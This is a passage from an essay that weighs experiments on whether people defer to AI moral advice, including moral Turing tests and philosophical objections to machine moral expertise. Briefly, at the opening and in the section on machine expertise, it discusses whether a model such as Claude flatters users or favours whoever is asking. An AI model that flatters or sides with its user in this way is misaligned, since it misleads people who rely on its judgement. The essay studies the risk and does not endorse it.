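The gap between support and resistance doesn't prove that Claude flatters users, because most people who ask for help with a wedding speech or a job application want nothing objectionable. To test for flattery, researchers would need to know how often Claude should have disagreed. The labels also came from a Claude model, which might find the values its developer had trained it to display. Outsiders can't recheck the labels because the conversations are private.

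The study's main limitation for assessing warrant is that it counted values without checking whether claims were correct. A reply accusing the manager of lying could be labeled "honesty" whether or not the accusation was correct. The figures show which considerations Claude tends to raise with users, and they come from models that Anthropic has since replaced. A study of warrant would have to follow up conversations like the daughter's after an inspector had established the facts.

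### Reasons or deference

People who change their minds after reading a model's moral advice may have weighed its reasons, or they may have deferred, meaning they believed the claim because the model made it. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) ran three online experiments in Britain to distinguish the two, using everyday dilemmas. In one, a man has promised to sell his laptop to his uncle for $200, then finds he could get $300 online.

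In the first experiment, 189 people read six dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote all the advice, but half the participants believed it came from a human philosopher, Frederick Shields. Some participants were always advised to put the other person first, such as by keeping a promise, and others were always advised to please themselves. All participants answered on a 100-point scale between the selfish option and the altruistic one.

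Participants' answers were about 13 points more selfish after selfish advice than after altruistic advice. It made no significant difference whether the advice was attributed to a philosopher or to a model, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable (57.6 out of 100, compared with 51.1 for the model).

The second experiment tested whether a bad record would put people off. Its 490 participants first judged a dilemma, then put questions of their own to a chatbot called "AdviceAI". For half of them, the researchers had told the chatbot to be useless. It advised one person whose teammates weren't doing their share to try daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. The participants then saw the first dilemma again, with sensible-looking advice that GPT-4o had written earlier, and gave a second answer. The study's statistical model implies these average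 shifts, where a plus sign means a move towards the altruistic option:

| What the chatbot had been like | After altruistic advice | After selfish advice |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | +6.2 points | −17.6 points |
| Useless | +11.5 points | −17.6 points |

Participants who had talked to the useless chatbot rated it much less trustworthy and were less willing to follow its advice in future, even though they had just followed its advice as much as the other participants had.

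The third experiment varied the reasons the chatbot gave for its advice. All 663 participants dealt with a useful chatbot, which then recommended the selfish option. One group got the recommendation with plausible reasons, a second with only a restatement of the dilemma, and a third with absurd reasons, such as that laptops may become sentient and feel underappreciated if they sell for only $200. The recommendation without reasons moved people 6.9 points towards selfishness, while the one with absurd reasons moved them 6.9 points the other way. Plausible reasons were not significantly more persuasive than no reasons.

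Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether a piece of advice "seems good enough" and then defer to it. They report that Krügel and colleagues independently found something similar using a single life-and-death dilemma. In that study, a recommendation from ChatGPT was no more persuasive when it came with a short justification.

The evidence for deference is good but not conclusive. The first two groups in the third experiment moved 8.4 points on average, so if they were about the same size, the group with plausible reasons must have moved about 10 points. The researchers had planned the study to detect a difference of roughly 9 points between the groups' final answers, so it might have missed a difference of about 3. The reasons in these dilemmas are also obvious. Anyone can see that $300 is more than $200, so a recommendation to take the higher offer may have led people to give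 more weight to a reason they already had, which isn't exactly deference.

These were also other people's dilemmas, and nothing depended on the answers. The daughter cares what happened to her parent, so she may read more carefully, or she may be so worried that she accepts the first plausible answer.

### Moral Turing tests and the newspaper ethicist

In Alan Turing's test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In a moral Turing test, the judge compares their moral judgements, and often also says whose are better. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, gave 299 American adults explanations, some written by people and some by GPT-4, of why various acts were or weren't wrong. Without knowing that any came from GPT-4, participants rated its explanations higher than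 the human ones on almost every measure, including how virtuous and trustworthy the author seemed. When they then had to pick out the machine's answers, they did better than chance. The researchers suggest that participants may have recognised GPT-4's answers because they seemed too good.

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, asked 230 people whether they agreed with moral judgements and whether they thought a machine had produced them. They tended to prefer the models' judgements, but were less likely to agree with a judgement if they thought a machine had produced it.

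That seems to conflict with the first experiment by Landes and colleagues, in which the label didn't change what people concluded. But Garcia and colleagues' participants were guessing the source, and someone may guess "machine" because they dislike the answer. Landes and colleagues assigned the labels at random, which rules this out, so their result is better evidence about a label's effect.

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) reports the comparison most favorable to a model. Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah.

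The word "perceived" in that title matters because people seem to rate advice largely by whether they like its conclusion. In the first experiment by Landes and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote altruistic and selfish advice to the same specification, but participants rated the quality of the altruistic advice 78.9 out of 100 and the selfish advice 39.2. If GPT-4o's conclusions were closer to most readers' opinions than Appiah's were, its advice would have scored higher even if his was better. Raters in the experiments by Kilov and colleagues didn't prefer philosophers' analyses, which raises the same doubt about such ratings.

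### Being persuaded and being entitled to believe

None of these experiments shows that anyone was entitled to the belief they ended up with. In the laptop case, people who read the altruistic advice moved towards keeping the promise, and people who read the selfish advice moved away from it. If there is a right answer, one group moved in the wrong direction despite listening in the same way as the other, so people who follow whatever advice they get are only as reliable as their adviser.

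In the experiments, the researchers told GPT-4o which side to argue for, so its recommendation was no evidence of which side was better. When the daughter asks an open question, by contrast, the model picks the answer. If it usually picks well, deferring to it will usually give her a true belief, but she would still need some reason to think that it picks well.

A track record could give users a reason to take the model's word, if it had done well on similar letters that inspectors later settled. But most users have no such record, and the second experiment suggests that many wouldn't use one, since its participants followed the chatbot even after watching it fail. They could argue that the final advice looked sensible, but that would justify taking the chatbot's reasons seriously, not taking its word.

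Reasons the daughter can check are a second ground, and they don't require her to trust the model. Landes and colleagues give the example of a friend who talks you out of buying a mountain bike by reminding you that you only want to ride five flat miles to work. You see for yourself that the friend is right. Similarly, if a model tells the daughter that the letter stopped families from asking for extra checks at night, she can find out whether they would have asked and judge how much that matters.

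Sound reasons can still mislead her if the model leaves out those on the other side. GPT-4o easily wrote four fluent sentences for keeping the promise and four for breaking it. Someone who read only one passage could have checked every sentence and still been badly informed. The daughter should therefore ask for the best case for the manager, preferably in a new conversation that doesn't reveal which side she is on, and compare the two cases.

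The third ground is independent agreement. Suppose two advisers each judge whether such letters were wrong, and each is right 80 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right in 64 per cent of cases and both wrong in 4 per cent. When they agree, the chance that they are right is:

0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.04) ≈ 0.94

If the second adviser repeats the first in half of all cases, both are right in 72 per cent of cases and both wrong in 12 per cent, so their agreement is right only about 86 per cent of the time. If the second always repeats the first, their agreement is right 80 per cent of the time, no more often than the first adviser alone.

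Two language models fall between these extremes, because they learn from much of the same text and their developers reward similar answers. A second opinion from another company's model adds some support, but less than one from a thoughtful person who hasn't seen the first answer. The daughter's sister wouldn't count as independent if she had already read what the model wrote, since she might have been persuaded by it, as the participants were.

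A reason the daughter has checked may be enough for her to raise the matter with the manager. But before she tells an inspector that the manager is callous, she would want more than a well-worded judgment from a model with no track record on such cases.

### Machines as moral experts

Some philosophers think machines could do more than offer considerations for users to check. As Landes and colleagues recount, Julian Savulescu and Hannah Maslen have proposed artificial advisers that correct people's biases. Others favour a machine that questions its user as Socrates would, and Eric Dietrich has suggested leaving moral decisions entirely to machines.

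The case for machine expertise rests on a modest definition of an expert as someone whose judgements in a subject are more reliable than most people's and who can explain them. This definition doesn't require feelings or a conscience. A model has been trained on far more discussion of honesty and care than any person could read, has no family or job at stake, and can work through many considerations without getting tired. If it also proved more reliable than most people on cases that were hard to judge at the time but later became clear, it would be odd to deny that it is an expert merely because it is a machine.

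The last condition matters most, and high ratings from the public don't satisfy it. Having no relative in the home doesn't make a model impartial, since it may favour whoever is asking. Relying on an expert adviser can also do harm. Landes and colleagues worry that people who defer will stop developing their own moral understanding, and cite research suggesting that relying on machines can make people worse at judging for themselves. A model that was right slightly more often than its users could leave them worse off if, after some years, they could no longer notice when it was wrong.

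Robert Sparrow, one of the two philosophers behind the testimony gap, objects to the project itself. In *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021), he draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita to argue that the force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of the person who makes it. For example, "You should tell your father the truth about his illness" carries weight from a woman who told her own father and stayed with him afterwards. She knows what she is asking, and she will have to live with her advice if it turns out to be cruel. When a model gives the same advice, it has no such experience to draw on, and nobody will be ashamed if the advice was wrong.

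A defender of machine advice can reply that a claim's truth doesn't depend on who makes it. A hypocrite who condemns the manager's letter may be right, and the daughter can learn from him that the letter was wrong. This reply is convincing when she wants to know whether families were entitled to hear about the cut, because she then needs only evidence from a reliable source.

Sparrow's second argument is harder to answer in this way. He holds that a moral dilemma is a problem for a particular person, not just for anyone in a similar situation. Suppose the daughter is deciding whether to forgive the manager, or whether to take her parent into her home. Two decent people in her position might decide differently without either making a mistake. If so, she can't learn what to do from a model's record on similar cases, because those cases don't have an answer that transfers to hers.

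A woman deciding whether to take in her parent might find a model useful, because it could prompt her to consider what she had promised her parent or who would help at night. But if it answered flatly that she ought to take her parent in, she could reasonably ask who stood behind that advice. A friend who gave the same advice could at least offer to help with the care. Anthropic and OpenAI publish the rules they hope their models will follow and warn that the models sometimes don't follow them. That is candid, but it falls far short of vouching for what a model tells her about her own family.
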